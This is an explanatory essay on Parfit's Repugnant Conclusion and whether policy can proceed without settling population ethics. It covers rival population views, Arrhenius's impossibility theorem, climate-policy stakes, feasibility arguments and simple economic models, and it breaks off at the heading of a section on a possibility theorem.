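# The Repugnant Conclusion in practice: making policy without settling population ethics

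## The Repugnant Conclusion and the problem it sets for policy

The Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that for any population of very good lives, there is a better, much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living. The British philosopher Derek Parfit named the claim and gave it its standard form in his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It belongs to population axiology, the part of ethics that ranks outcomes that differ in how many people live, who they are and how well they live. Many people reject the claim when they first meet it, but it follows from assumptions about value that look harmless, and the theories that philosophers and economists have devised to avoid it have unwelcome implications of their own.

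Population ethics matters in practice because many decisions change how many people will ever be born. *Population axiology*, Greaves's survey of the field, mentions having another child, funding condom distribution in developing countries, prioritizing young patients over old ones (the young may go on to have children), and trying to stop climate change from reducing the number of people the Earth can sustain. To rank such options by their results, a government needs some view about the value of lives that would exist under one option but not another.

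### Parfit's claim and the idea of a life barely worth living

Parfit imagined a population of at least ten billion people, all with excellent lives. In his formulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes, there must be some much larger imaginable population whose existence would be better, other things being equal, "even though its members have lives that are barely worth living". This proviso sets aside rights, promises and desert, so the two populations differ only in the number of lives and their quality. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had come close to this when he wrote that population should grow past the point of greatest average happiness, to the point of greatest total happiness.

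Parfit reached the conclusion through a puzzle about identity. Suppose a woman is ill, and any child she conceives now will have a permanent handicap, while a child she conceives a few months later will not. It seems she ought to wait. But waiting doesn't benefit the child she would have had now, because a different child will exist instead. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A simple explanation of why she should wait is that the best outcome contains the greatest quantity of whatever makes life worth living, no matter who enjoys it. This explanation fits her case well, but it also implies that enough extra lives can make up for any loss in quality of life.

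In this literature, well-being covers everything that makes a life go well or badly for the person who lives it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2014), in *Social, Economic, and Ethical Concepts and Methods*, describes three accounts of well-being: satisfying one's preferences, having good feelings such as pleasure, and having ordinary goods such as health, a long life and a part in a good community. Population axiologists mostly leave open which account is right and give each person a single number for lifetime well-being. Using these numbers requires strong assumptions. Thornley points out that critical-set views, which are related to the critical-level view below, assume that levels of well-being are comparable between people and can be measured on an interval scale, on which one difference in well-being can be twice another.

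Some theories also need a zero point. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, sets it at the well-being of a life with no good or bad components, and counts any life above that level as worth living. Where the line falls depends on one's account of well-being. A hedonist would say that a life of a few happy days is worth living, but someone who thinks well-being consists of a list of goods might not. Parfit described a life just above zero in two ways, as one in which the ecstasies barely outweigh the agonies and as one of uniformly poor pleasures, with potatoes to eat and Muzak to listen to. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics*, add that the lives might simply be shorter, perhaps 40 years on average compared with 80 for the better-off population.

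The philosopher John Broome doubts that "a life barely worth living" is one clear idea. A review of his book *Weighing Lives* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains that the phrase covers two levels of well-being. One is the level at which a life is only just worth continuing. *A Life Worth Living* (2004), a chapter of the book, defines this as the point where living longer is exactly as good for the person as not doing so. The other is the level at which adding a new life makes the world only slightly better than leaving it out. A life could be well worth continuing for the person who has it and still fall below the level at which adding it improves the world.

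According to Vallentyne's summary, Broome's own theory has a vague positive level for adding a life. Bykvist (2007) shows that this theory still implies a version of the conclusion, in which a big enough population just above Broome's level is better than a smaller one with very good lives. How repugnant that is depends on how good lives at that level are, and Parfit (2016) conceded that the result would be much less repugnant if they were "reasonably good", as Broome supposes. Nebel (2022) reports in *Totalism without Repugnance* that other philosophers suspect people recoil from the conclusion because they underestimate lives barely worth living. The unclarity is also a practical problem. The IPCC warns that a ranking by total well-being has no determinate meaning until someone settles which level counts as zero.

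### Five views, and what they imply

Let *n* be the number of people in an outcome and *Q* their average lifetime well-being. On the total view, an outcome is better when the sum of well-being in it, *nQ*, is greater. On the average view, it is better when *Q*, taken over everyone who ever lives, is higher. On a critical-level view, an added life improves the outcome only if its well-being exceeds a fixed level *c*, so the outcome's value is *n*(*Q* − *c*).

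Take two populations. A has 10 billion people, each with well-being 100, and Z has 2,000 billion people, each with well-being 1.

| View | Value of A | Value of Z | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 billion | 2,000 billion | Z |
| Average | 100 | 1 | A |
| Critical-level, with *c* = 5 | 950 billion | −8,000 billion | A |

The total view yields the Repugnant Conclusion because adding lives at level 1 raises the total without limit, so any population of more than 1,000 billion such lives beats A. On the critical-level view, each life in Z counts for minus 4, so extra people only make Z worse. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* notes that views of this form avoid the conclusion if and only if the critical level is positive. But the critical-level view still implies a similar conclusion. A population of 1,000 billion people at level 6 has a value of 1,000 billion,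 more than A's 950 billion. Greaves describes the resulting dilemma. If the critical level is low, the similar conclusion is hardly less repugnant than the original, but if the level is high, the view implies that adding people whose lives are clearly good makes things worse.

Variable-value views are a compromise between the total and the average views. Added good lives improve the outcome, but by less and less as the population grows. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng's version multiplies *Q* by the sum 1 + *k* + *k*² + … instead of by *n*, with one term for each person and *k* a constant between 0 and 1. However many people there are, this sum never exceeds 1/(1 − *k*). With *k* at 0.9 the ceiling is 10, so A has a value of about 1,000 and Z a value of about 10, and adding more lives at level 1 can't raise Z above 10. The view is close to the total view for very small populations and to the average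 view for very large ones.

On person-affecting views, the value of an outcome depends on how it affects particular people, so creating a happy person is not in itself an improvement. If everyone in A would also exist in Z, A is better for each of them and therefore the better outcome. If A and Z have no members in common, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a strict version of the view makes them equally good or incomparable. This is an unsatisfying way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because it still does not rank A above Z.

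Person-affecting views come in many versions, each with its own problems. Some count only people who exist now, so a blissful future and a hellish one are equally good if nobody now alive is in either. "Necessitarian" versions count only people who will exist whatever one decides. On a third group of views, the aim is to minimise harm, measured by how far each person falls short of the best life she could have had. Greaves objects that on both the necessitarian and harm-minimising views, the ranking of two outcomes can flip when a third option becomes available. Bykvist raises a more basic difficulty in Bowman and Berndt Rasmussen (2020), *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*. Nearly everyone agrees that creating a miserable person makes the world worse. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, her existence must be worse for her than her non-existence, but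 it is hard to see how non-existence could be better for anyone.

### The Sadistic Conclusion and Arrhenius's theorem

Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox makes it harder to simply replace the total view with one of the others. Parfit starts with A, the 10 billion people at level 100, and adds 10 billion others at level 50 without affecting anyone in A. The new lives are good and harm nobody, so the outcome seems no worse. He then compares this mixed population, whose average is 75, with 20 billion people who are all at 80. The equal population has a higher average, a higher total and no inequality, so it seems better. If all these outcomes are comparable, 20 billion people at 80 are better than 10 billion at 100. Repeating the two steps leads to ever larger populations with ever lower well-being, and eventually to one like Z.

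The average, critical-level and variable-value views all block the argument at its first step, since on each of them adding people with good lives can make an outcome worse. But adding a smaller number of people with bad lives may then be less bad than adding many people with good lives. Arrhenius named this implication the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people with negative well-being than people with positive well-being, when neither addition affects anyone else.

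He illustrates it with a population of one person at level 100, to which we can add either two people at level 1 or one person at level minus 1. On Ng's view, with *k* at 0.9, adding the two people gives a value of about 92 and adding the one gives about 94, so it is better to add the person whose life is bad. The same problem arises for the average view, which gives 34 with the two happy people and 49.5 with the unhappy one, and for a critical-level view with the level set at 5, which gives 87 and 89. Of these views, only the total view favours adding the good lives, with 102 against 99.

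Critical-level views also have a stronger implication, which Arrhenius calls the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. For any population in which everyone has a bad life, there is a worse one in which everyone's life is worth living. With the critical level still at 5, a billion people at welfare level minus 100 have a total value of minus 105 billion, while thirty billion people at level 1 have a lower total value of minus 120 billion.

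A theory can keep the first step of Parfit's argument and still avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Theodore Sider constructed one as a counterexample, without endorsing it. It ranks people with good lives from best off to worst off and gives each a smaller weight than the one before. If the first weight is 1 and each later weight is two thirds of the last, a pair of people at 100 and 20 has a value of about 113, while a pair who are both at 65 has a value of about 108. The theory therefore prefers the first pair, although it has less total well-being and shares it less equally. Greaves finds this unacceptable, and it is hard to disagree, since hardly anyone would give up well-being to get more inequality, even among those who think equality has no value in itself.

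Arrhenius proved in 2000 that this pattern of failure is not bad luck. His theorem concerns welfarist axiologies, which rank outcomes by people's well-being alone. It states that no such ranking can meet all six of the following conditions:

1. Dominance. Of two populations of equal size, if everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
2. Addition. If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the original population, it is at least as bad to add a greater number who are worse off still.
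3. Minimal Non-Extreme Priority. For some number of people, adding that many very good lives together with one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding equally many lives in all, each barely worth living.
4. Avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion.
5. Avoidance of the Sadistic Conclusion.
6. Avoidance of the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, on which an equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average well-being.

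Minimal Non-Extreme Priority rules out only the extreme position that no number of excellent lives could make up for one slightly bad life. The other conditions are also undemanding, which is why the result troubles people.

The most direct response is to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Greaves observes that every known impossibility theorem in population ethics includes among its conditions the denial of this conclusion or a close variant, and that the total view satisfies all the other conditions. Arrhenius and colleagues reply that the variants can be harder to accept. According to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, a large population made up of lives barely worth living and any number of terrible lives can be better than one in which everyone thrives. Economists continue to look for alternatives. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) argues that both can be avoided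 within the standard axioms of population economics. Arrhenius's theorem proves that his conditions cannot all be met, so a ranking that avoids both conclusions must give up another of his conditions or rely on a different understanding of the two conclusions.

Rejecting the idea that morality is only about producing good outcomes does not help either, because people who believe in rights and duties usually also think it matters, at least somewhat, whether the world goes better or worse. Greaves adds that Arrhenius has derived parallel theorems about what one ought to choose, which do not mention better or worse outcomes.

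### From the theory of value to a worry about policy

These problems matter to a government only if its decisions affect the size of the population. Broome and the IPCC have climate change in mind. In *Climate Change, Risk, and Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2018) lists heat waves, storms, floods, droughts, famines and disease as ways that warming can kill people or prevent their birth. He also stresses unlikely disasters. He reports that with greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million, the risk of four degrees of warming is about 7.1 per cent, and the risk of six degrees or more is 1.8 per cent. Ships carry lifeboats that they will probably never need, and a small chance of a collapse in population could similarly weigh heavily in the choice of a climate policy. Broome thinks the loss of population may be a major part of what makes such a catastrophe bad.

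The IPCC similarly found no consensus on the value of population and called this "a serious difficulty" for evaluating climate policy, one that the literature had largely ignored. It wrote that whether society should promote total well-being, average well-being or something else would "make a great difference to the conclusions we reach". Broome concluded pessimistically that uncertainty about the value of population keeps us from working out what to do, although "climate change will not wait while we sort ourselves out".

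One can write the worry as an argument with four premises:

1. Policies change how many people will live.
2. To rank policies by their results, one must put a value on that change.
3. Theories of population give conflicting rankings.
4. Nobody has established which theory is right.

It seems to follow that we do not know which policies to choose.

The conflict between theories can arise with populations of ordinary size, not just with trillions of people. Much policy aims to raise well-being per head, which the IPCC identifies with the average view. On that view, a collapse in population is not bad in itself, and there is a strong case for population control as a way to limit warming. Many of the economic models that estimate the best carbon tax use the total view instead. On the total view, an extra person's own well-being counts in favour of a larger population, but she and her descendants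 also cause emissions and use scarce resources. If the damage to others exceeds her own well-being, the total view also favours a smaller population. If it does not, the two views disagree.

A deflationary response is an argument that a puzzle in population axiology has little or no bearing on what policymakers should do. Arrhenius, who proved the theorem, has developed two such responses with Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears. One is that theories that disagree about the value of a population may still recommend the same policy. That policy may be a corner solution, a best option that lies at the limit of what is feasible, such as cutting emissions as fast as possible.

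The limited size of real populations also bears on the claim that no theory of population ethics is established. The impossibility theorem requires populations of unlimited size, but any real decision could produce only a finite range of population sizes. Within this bounded domain, a theory might satisfy suitably limited versions of all the theorem's conditions. This would remove an obstacle to finding an adequate theory for policy, though it would not show which of the adequate theories is correct.

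Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, question the same premise on different grounds. In earlier work they had argued that all the leading theories imply some version of the Repugnant Conclusion once we include people whom the choice does not affect. If so, the conclusion is no reason to prefer one of these theories to another. They have also questioned the premise that policy changes population, at least for measures to lower the birth rate, which they argue would have only a modest effect on population size in the coming decades.

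One can also accept every premise and reject the inference. People often act sensibly without knowing which of several theories is true. Some philosophers would choose between options by expected moral value, which is the average of an option's value under each rival theory, weighted by how likely that theory is to be right.

### Why population effects cannot simply be ignored

The remaining premise to challenge is that one must value changes in population at all. Policymakers almost never do, and Arrhenius, borrowing a phrase from Broome, calls the matter the elephant in the room of climate policy. A possible reason is what Broome named the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a person to the world without affecting anyone else makes the world neither better nor worse. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."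 If he is right, an analyst may count the effects of a growing population on everyone else's lives and leave out the value of the new lives.

Few people would extend this neutrality to lives of terrible suffering. The more common position is the procreation asymmetry, which holds that the happiness a person would enjoy gives us no moral reason to create her, but the misery she would suffer gives us a reason not to. Arrhenius and colleagues suspect that most people drawn to neutrality really hold this weaker view, though they cite a survey by Spears in which only a minority of respondents endorsed it.

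There is a short argument against both. Take the present population and consider two additions of the same size, one of people whose lives are only slightly good and one of people whose lives are excellent. If each addition is neutral, meaning it leaves the world exactly as good as before, then the two resulting worlds are equally good. But the world with the excellent lives is plainly better. The asymmetry does not avoid this problem, because all the added lives are good.

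The argument relies on reading "neither better nor worse" as "equally good", which a defender of neutrality can reject. A world with an extra person and the world without her may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Two additions can each be incomparable with the original world even if one is better than the other, so the contradiction disappears. Wlodek Rabinowicz states the intuition in a way that allows for incomparability, as the claim that an added life makes the world neither better nor worse if its level of well-being falls within a certain range.

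If any difference in who exists makes two outcomes incomparable, then a future of bliss is no better than a future of hell when different people live in each. Nor would it be worse to add one person whose arrival turned everyone else's life from blissful to hellish. Greaves accepts that some outcomes with different populations may be incomparable but thinks this much incomparability cannot be right.

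Even a more modest amount of incomparability can prevent harms to existing people from making a policy worse, a feature that Broome calls greediness. Suppose ten people have well-being 100 each, and that adding an eleventh at level 10 gives a world incomparable with the first. Now suppose a different policy leaves the ten at 99 each and gives the eleventh person 90. This is better than the world in which she has 10, since the same people exist in both and her gain of 80 far exceeds their combined loss of 10. If the original world were better than this new one, it would also be better than the world in which she has 10, which contradicts the assumption that those two are incomparable. So the new policy is not worse than the original, although it harms all ten people and otherwise only adds a life that was supposed to count for nothing. An analyst who relied on this kind of neutrality could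 not say that a policy which harms everyone now alive is worse than the status quo, as long as it also led to the right sort of extra birth.

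## Whether real policy choices can lead to the Repugnant Conclusion

In theory, the total view, which holds that extra lives have value of their own, would lead a government to choose Z, the enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living. But a government can only choose among populations that the available land, energy and materials could support, and Z may not be one of them.

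### Imaginable and feasible populations

Parfit agreed that nobody will ever face a choice between A and Z. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, an essay first published in 1986, Parfit (2004) wrote that limited resources would prevent us from producing the greatest sum of happiness in this way. He called overcoming this obstacle "merely technically impossible". We can imagine Z just by changing some assumptions about resources, and he thought that was enough to test a moral principle.

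Parfit contrasted Z with Robert Nozick's Utility Monster, a being who gains more happiness from any resources than other people lose by giving them up. Its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as ours to outweigh the rest of humanity. Parfit thought nobody could imagine such a life, so the Utility Monster could not serve as a test. Z is easier to imagine because it consists of very many drab lives.

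Parfit also explained why people cannot defend a principle by saying that its unwelcome implications are not feasible. If only the relief or prevention of suffering mattered, the best outcome would be the painless destruction of all life on Earth. Someone who held this view could not defend it by replying that nobody can bring this about, because they would have to regret that nobody can. By the same reasoning, a supporter of the total view has to regret that the Earth cannot hold Z.

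This is a good reply on behalf of the theory of value, but a policymaker could share the regret and still never do anything repugnant. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion*, a joint statement by Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 other philosophers and economists, includes this among its reasons for giving the conclusion less attention, though not all of them endorse this reason. It also suggests that when we adjust our principles and our judgements about cases to fit each other, cases that could really arise may deserve more weight than infeasible ones. If so, feasibility matters even to the choice of a theory, contrary to what Parfit thought.

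Parfit thought a milder choice could be real. In his essay, population B has twice as many people as A, all worse off than the people in A but more than half as well off. He wrote that a country, or mankind, could actually face a choice between A and B as the results of two rates of population growth over many years. The total view ranks B above A, and Parfit believed most people would disagree. So even if Z is infeasible, the total view could recommend something many people would reject.

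### Shiell's proof

The economist Leslie Shiell turned the point about resources into a theorem in *The Repugnant Conclusion and Utilitarianism under Domain Restrictions* (2008). Shiell defines the Repugnant Conclusion much as Parfit does. When the set of alternatives has no limits, the total view leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, and the critical-level view leads to a similar conclusion about lives barely above the critical level.

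Shiell then restricts the alternatives to those that satisfy five assumptions:

1. Resources are bounded.
2. Matter is conserved.
3. People always prefer more consumption, but each further unit matters less to them.
4. Each person needs some positive amount of consumption to survive.
5. Each person needs some positive amount of consumption for life to reach the neutral level, where it is neither good nor bad for her.

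On this restricted set, neither the total view nor the critical-level view exhibits the conclusion.

The argument relies heavily on the fifth assumption, that a life needs a certain amount of consumption just to reach neutral. Given this assumption, limited resources can support only a limited number of lives slightly above neutral. Each of these lives adds almost nothing to total well-being, so the total is small. Without the assumption, the Repugnant Conclusion can still follow even when resources are limited. Suppose that well-being equals the square root of consumption, which makes any life with some consumption worth living. If *N* people share resources *R* equally, their total well-being is √(*RN*), which grows without limit as *N* grows. Parfit likewise called it an "obvious oversight" to think that resources produce the most happiness when they all go to people whose lives are barely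 worth living, since most of those resources would only bring the people up to neutral.

Shiell (2004) made an earlier version of this argument in *Classical (Generalized) Utilitarianism and the Repugnant Conclusion*, concluding that the Repugnant Conclusion results from applying utilitarian principles to certain sets of options and is not inherent in the principles. Arrhenius and colleagues observe that Shiell's proof depends on removing options, whereas their own approach keeps every population and limits where the principles apply.

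Shiell's theorem implies only that at least one prosperous population has no better alternative in which people's lives are barely worth living. On the total view, a larger and much poorer population may still be better than some prosperous one that we could have had instead. We need a more specific model to find out how poor the best feasible population would be.

### A model of people sharing fixed resources

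The following model is only an illustration. Suppose *N* people share a fixed amount of resources *R* equally, so that each consumes *c* = *R*/*N*. Each person's well-being is ln(*c*/*c*₀), where *c*₀ is the level of consumption at which life is neutral. With this formula, doubling anyone's consumption adds the same amount, about 0.69, to her well-being. Total well-being is

*W* = *N* ln(*R*/(*Nc*₀)).

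Adding one more person raises the total by her well-being, but the others have to give up *c* units of consumption between them to provide for her. One unit is worth about 1/*c* in well-being to someone who consumes *c*, so the others lose 1 in total. Adding people therefore raises the total while well-being per person is above 1 and lowers it once well-being per person is below 1. The total peaks when ln(*c*/*c*₀) = 1, at a consumption of about 2.72*c*₀ per person.

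If 5 billion people each consume 20*c*₀, each has well-being of 3.0, and their total well-being is 15 billion. The best population on the total view is 7.4 times as large, or about 37 billion people, each a third as well off, with a total of 37 billion. If the population grew further, until everyone had well-being of 0.01, there would be 99 billion people but a total of only about 1 billion. That is much worse than the original outcome, so the Repugnant Conclusion fails here, as Shiell's theorem implies.

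The lives of the 37 billion are better than barely worth living, since each person could lose 63 per cent of her consumption before her life fell to neutral. But anyone who thinks that Parfit's B is worse than A will probably object to this outcome as well, because the population is larger but each person has two thirds less well-being. By contrast, on a critical-level view with the level set at 1, the best outcome has a well-being of 2 per person and a population 2.7 times the original. On the average view, any increase in population makes things worse.

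The exact figures depend on the formula for well-being. Suppose instead that well-being is 1 − *c*₀/*c*, which can never exceed 1 however rich a person becomes. Someone who consumes 20*c*₀ has a well-being of 0.95, and total well-being peaks when each person consumes 2*c*₀ and has a well-being of 0.5. The total view now prefers ten times as many people, each a little more than half as well off. They consume less than the people in the logarithmic model but lose a smaller share of their well-being. John Q (2023), in *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, would object to reading much into any such number, because he regards utility as a theoretical construct for comparing allocations of resources and denies that it is a quantity in people's heads that can be measured and added up.

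### What makes the best population richer or poorer

People produce things as well as consume them. Suppose total output is proportional to *N*^θ, where *N* is the population and θ is below 1, so that a 1 per cent larger population produces θ per cent more. A newcomer then produces part of what she consumes, so the others lose only 1 − θ when she arrives, and the best level of well-being falls to 1 − θ.

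The effect is the opposite if each person also uses up a fixed *k* units of resources that don't raise their well-being, perhaps on basic infrastructure. A newcomer then takes *c* + *k* from the others, who together lose 1 + *k*/*c* in well-being, so total well-being peaks when each person's well-being is above 1. The table shows both effects for a population that starts with 20*c*₀ per person.

| Assumption | Best consumption per head | Best well-being per head | Population compared with the start |
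|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed resources only | 2.72*c*₀ | 1.00 | 7.4 times |
| Output grows with θ = 0.5 | 1.65*c*₀ | 0.50 | 147 times |
| Output grows with θ = 0.9 | 1.11*c*₀ | 0.10 | 3.8 trillion times |
| Fixed cost of 5*c*₀ per person | 6.14*c*₀ | 1.81 | 2.2 times |
| Fixed cost of 10*c*₀ per person | 8.65*c*₀ | 2.16 | 1.6 times |

With θ at 0.9, the result is close to Parfit's Z. But it requires the economy to grow almost as fast as the population while the population grows by a factor of several trillion, which no economy on a finite planet could do. If θ changes as the population grows, the best level of well-being is still 1 − θ, but θ must be measured at the best population size, not today's. The total view would therefore favour lives barely above neutral only if an extra person still produced almost as much as the average person after crowding had made everyone poor. This seems unlikely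 if land and energy are the scarce inputs by then.

At present, however, a larger population may make people better off. Eden and Kuruc (2023) calibrated a long-run model in which a larger population produces more innovation but also strains natural resources. They found that, at current levels, a larger population goes with higher income per head. They also take trends in the share of income that goes to natural resources as evidence that humanity is still some way below the population that would maximise income. In the model above, this means θ is currently greater than 1, so there would be no conflict between the number of people and how well off they are until the population was considerably larger.

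Technology could also lower *c*₀. If each person needed half as much to reach neutral well-being, the best population would be twice as large, but its members would still have a well-being of 1. Much larger reductions, such as those that simulated minds might allow, could make the best population astronomically large without making its members' lives any worse.

### Economists' models of optimal population growth

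The economist Francis Edgeworth argued in 1925 that maximising total welfare leads to the largest population and the lowest standard of living. Later economists tested the idea in growth models where capital accumulates and a planner chooses how fast the population grows. In *Assessing Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion within a canonical endogenous growth set-up*, Boucekkine and Fabbri (2013) asked when such a planner would choose a path that resembles the Repugnant Conclusion, which they defined as one where the population grows for ever while consumption per head keeps shrinking.

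In the working-paper version, Boucekkine and Fabbri (2010) assume that output is proportional to capital, which they take broadly to include skills and natural resources. At each moment, social welfare is

*N*^γ · *c*^(1−σ)/(1−σ),

and the planner adds this up over all future time, discounting later welfare at a rate ρ. Setting γ to 1 gives the total view, and setting it to 0 gives a version of the average view. The number σ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Population growth dilutes the capital available to each person.

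If dilution is proportional to population growth, the planner always chooses either the fastest or the slowest population growth possible. With σ above 1, which the two economists consider realistic, the planner chooses the slowest, so the population shrinks and the Repugnant Conclusion cannot arise. It can arise with σ below 1. In the standard case, on the total view, the planner chooses a growing and ever poorer population when ρ is greater than the productivity of capital.

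Boucekkine and Fabbri then suppose that moderate population growth helps the economy while rapid growth harms it. Under this assumption, the Repugnant Conclusion can also arise with σ above 1, if the discount rate is high enough or capital wears out fast enough. Under some conditions, moving from the total view towards the average view even makes it more likely.

The welfare formula explains this seemingly paradoxical last result. When σ is above 1, the formula gives a negative number at every level of consumption (−1/*c* for each person when σ is 2, for example). Every life therefore counts as bad, however rich the person is, and a planner who gives more weight to the number of people wants fewer of them. If the planner still chooses a growing population, it is because growth makes the economy more productive. When σ is below 1, the formula gives a positive number at every positive level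 of consumption, so even a destitute life counts as worth living. Shiell excluded this assumption. Neither case has a positive level of consumption at which life is neutral, so we can learn little from the results about whether the total view would favour lives just above such a level.

Discounting also strongly affects these results. In the model, a higher discount rate ρ always makes the Repugnant Conclusion easier to reach, because the planner lets present people consume capital that later people would need. The total view, as philosophers usually state it, gives a life the same weight whenever it is lived, so a planner who followed it would have less reason to leave later generations poor.

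Marsiglio (2010), in *Endogenous Growth, Population Growth and the Repugnant Conclusion*, finds that the conclusion arises in a growth model when consumption growth is negative and fertility stays above mortality. The population again grows while its members get poorer, but the finding does not show whether their lives come close to neutral.

Exhaustible resources can reverse Edgeworth's claim, at least for the present. In most models, a planner who puts more weight on population size chooses a larger population. In *Optimal population and exhaustible resource constraints*, Lawson and Spears show that when the economy depends on a resource that runs out and the discount rate is low enough, such a planner instead chooses a smaller population today. A natural explanation is that people alive now use up what later people would need, and a planner who cares about numbers cares about those later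 people too. In their numerical illustration based on climate change, the effect is large enough, with plausible values, to change the direction of the best population policy.

The resource-sharing model can also represent this situation if *R* is a stock that has to last for all time and *N* counts everyone who will ever live. A population 7.4 times as large could then mean the same number of people alive at once for 7.4 times as long. On the total view, the best outcome would be a modest standard of living and a long future. That is much less like Z as people usually picture it, and a government could pursue it without trying to raise the birth rate.

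### Are ordinary lives already barely worth living?

The argument so far assumes that well-off people today have lives far above neutral. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a philosopher who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, doubts this. In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020), he suggests that lives in Z may be much like ordinary lives in well-ordered countries, with ups and downs that add up to perhaps +1 hedon, his unit of happiness. He adds that many ordinary lives may not be worth living. If he is right, a world of people with lives barely worth living is clearly feasible, because our world is already close to that.

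Petersen, in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, questions whether ordinary lives can be so close to the point where life stops being worth living. He imagines a privileged man who loses an arm, has to give up golf and tennis, and finds new hobbies that do not make up for the loss. His life is significantly worse, but it would be strange to say it is no longer worth living. Tännsjö has replied that members of a disabled people's organisation told him their lives were different but no worse once they had adapted. Petersen accepts that many people recover in this way but doubts that all do. He taught philosophy to people with mental illnesses, and everyone he talked to said their lives were worse than before they became ill but still worth living.

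Testimony of this kind is not conclusive, since people may misjudge how good their lives are. But Tännsjö's claim also fits badly with what most people believe about money. In the resource-sharing model, a person with well-being of 0.1 would fall below neutral if she lost a tenth of her consumption. Hardly anyone thinks such a cut would make an affluent life not worth living. Tännsjö could reply that consumption affects happiness much less than the model assumes, but if that is true, the model is also a poor guide to the best population.

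Petersen points out that "a life barely worth living" can mean a life whose total well-being is only just positive, or a life in which each day is only just worth living. Eighty years of such days could add up to a lot of well-being. The first meaning also covers a life that is neutral except for one brief pleasure, which is clearly unlike the life of a prosperous Scandinavian. Tännsjö's comparison is therefore more plausible for some versions of Z than for others.

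Even if he is right about ordinary lives, the total view would not necessarily favour keeping people at that level. If everyone now has well-being of 0.1 and resources are fixed, total well-being is highest with about 41 per cent of the present population, each person ten times as well off. In this case the total view recommends the opposite of the Repugnant Conclusion, because people close to neutral use a lot of resources and get little well-being from them. It would favour a larger population only if θ were above 0.9.

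Petersen reports a related point that Arrhenius made against Tännsjö. Suppose that people today have very low positive well-being, and compare a future with a vastly larger population at the same level (Z) to one with today's number of people, all very well off (A). Arrhenius found A obviously better. Petersen does not find it obvious, and compares the choice to one between giving his elderly father a drug for 50 more very happy years and having a child with an ordinary privileged life. However, the two futures may not both be available. If the best lives that any policy could produce are only slightly better than our own, then on Tännsjö's assumptions A is out of reach and Z is not.

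Longer lives might make A feasible. Tännsjö imagines A as a world whose people live much as we do but for many hundreds of years, and Z as a world where generations with ordinary lifespans succeed one another. A society that could greatly extend life might have to choose between using its resources for existing people and leaving them for new people. On the total view, leaving them for new people could be better even if each new life contained far less well-being than an extended one. This case comes closer than the others to a real choice between A and Z, but the lives in its Z would be as good as ours, and Tännsjö reasonably doubts that A is obviously the better world.

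## Moral principles limited to possible population sizes

Arrhenius and colleagues restrict the scope of moral principles, rather than the set of populations as Shiell did. For example, the principle of Mere Addition says that adding people with good lives does not make a population worse, other things being equal. Under their proposal, a policymaker would accept this principle for populations of any size that a real decision could produce, and take no position on larger ones. The restriction matters because Arrhenius's impossibility theorem relies on populations of unlimited size.

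### Why a limit might matter

Cowen (2001), in *Resolving The Repugnant Conclusion*, gave an older argument for distrusting unlimited numbers. He compared Parfit's claim to Pascal's Wager, which holds that one should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite bliss is worth any finite sacrifice. Many people reject the Wager because the infinite bliss outweighs every other consideration, but Cowen pointed out that the argument also works without infinity. However unlikely God's existence and however pleasant an unbeliever's life, some finite amount of bliss would make belief the better bet, provided we can choose that amount after fixing the other numbers. The Repugnant Conclusion has the same structure, since we first decide how good a drab life is and then choose enough such lives to outweigh the alternative.

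If we have to set a maximum population size in advance, Parfit's claim that there must be a better population of drab lives weakens to the claim that there might be one. Cowen thought this turned the Repugnant Conclusion from a matter of logic into an empirical question.

Arrhenius and colleagues set their upper limit far above any population that an expert expects to matter, so that no real decision falls outside it. It could be 10⁸⁰, an estimate of the number of atoms in the universe, or 10⁵⁸, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of how many simulated human lives the universe's available energy could support. Their lower limit is the number of people already born, although their argument would also work with zero.

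### A formula that covers the main views

Arrhenius and colleagues state their proposal with a formula that covers many theories of population:

*W* = *g*(*n*) [*h*((1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ)) − *h*(*f*(*a*))].

*W* is the value of a population of *n* people, and *x*ᵢ is the well-being of person *i*. The other symbols have the following roles:

- *f* converts each person's well-being into a contribution to the average. If *f* rises more slowly at higher levels, a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off.
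- *h* converts the average of these contributions into a measure of how well off the population is.
- *a* is a critical level, which can be zero or positive.
- *g* determines how much weight the number of people gets.

The functions *f*, *g* and *h* never decrease. In the simplest case, *f* and *h* leave numbers unchanged and *a* is zero, so *W* = *g*(*n*)*Q*, where *Q* is average well-being. This gives the total view if *g*(*n*) = *n*, and the average view if *g* is constant. Ng's variable-value view uses the sum 1 + *k* + *k*² + … for *g*. A straight-line *g* with a positive *a* gives the critical-level view.

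The functions *f* and *h* add concern for the worse off. Suppose *f* takes the square root and *h* squares the result. For two people at levels 100 and 0, the average of the square roots is 5, and squaring it gives 25. The formula gives this pair the same value as a pair who are both at 25, although the first pair's average well-being is 50. This is a form of egalitarianism. If *h* instead leaves the average of the square roots unchanged, and *g*(*n*) = *n*, the result is prioritarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being after giving extra weight to gains for the worse off.

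The formula does not cover person-affecting views or views that weight people by their rank in the population, such as the view that only the worst-off person matters.

### The possibility theorem and its proof

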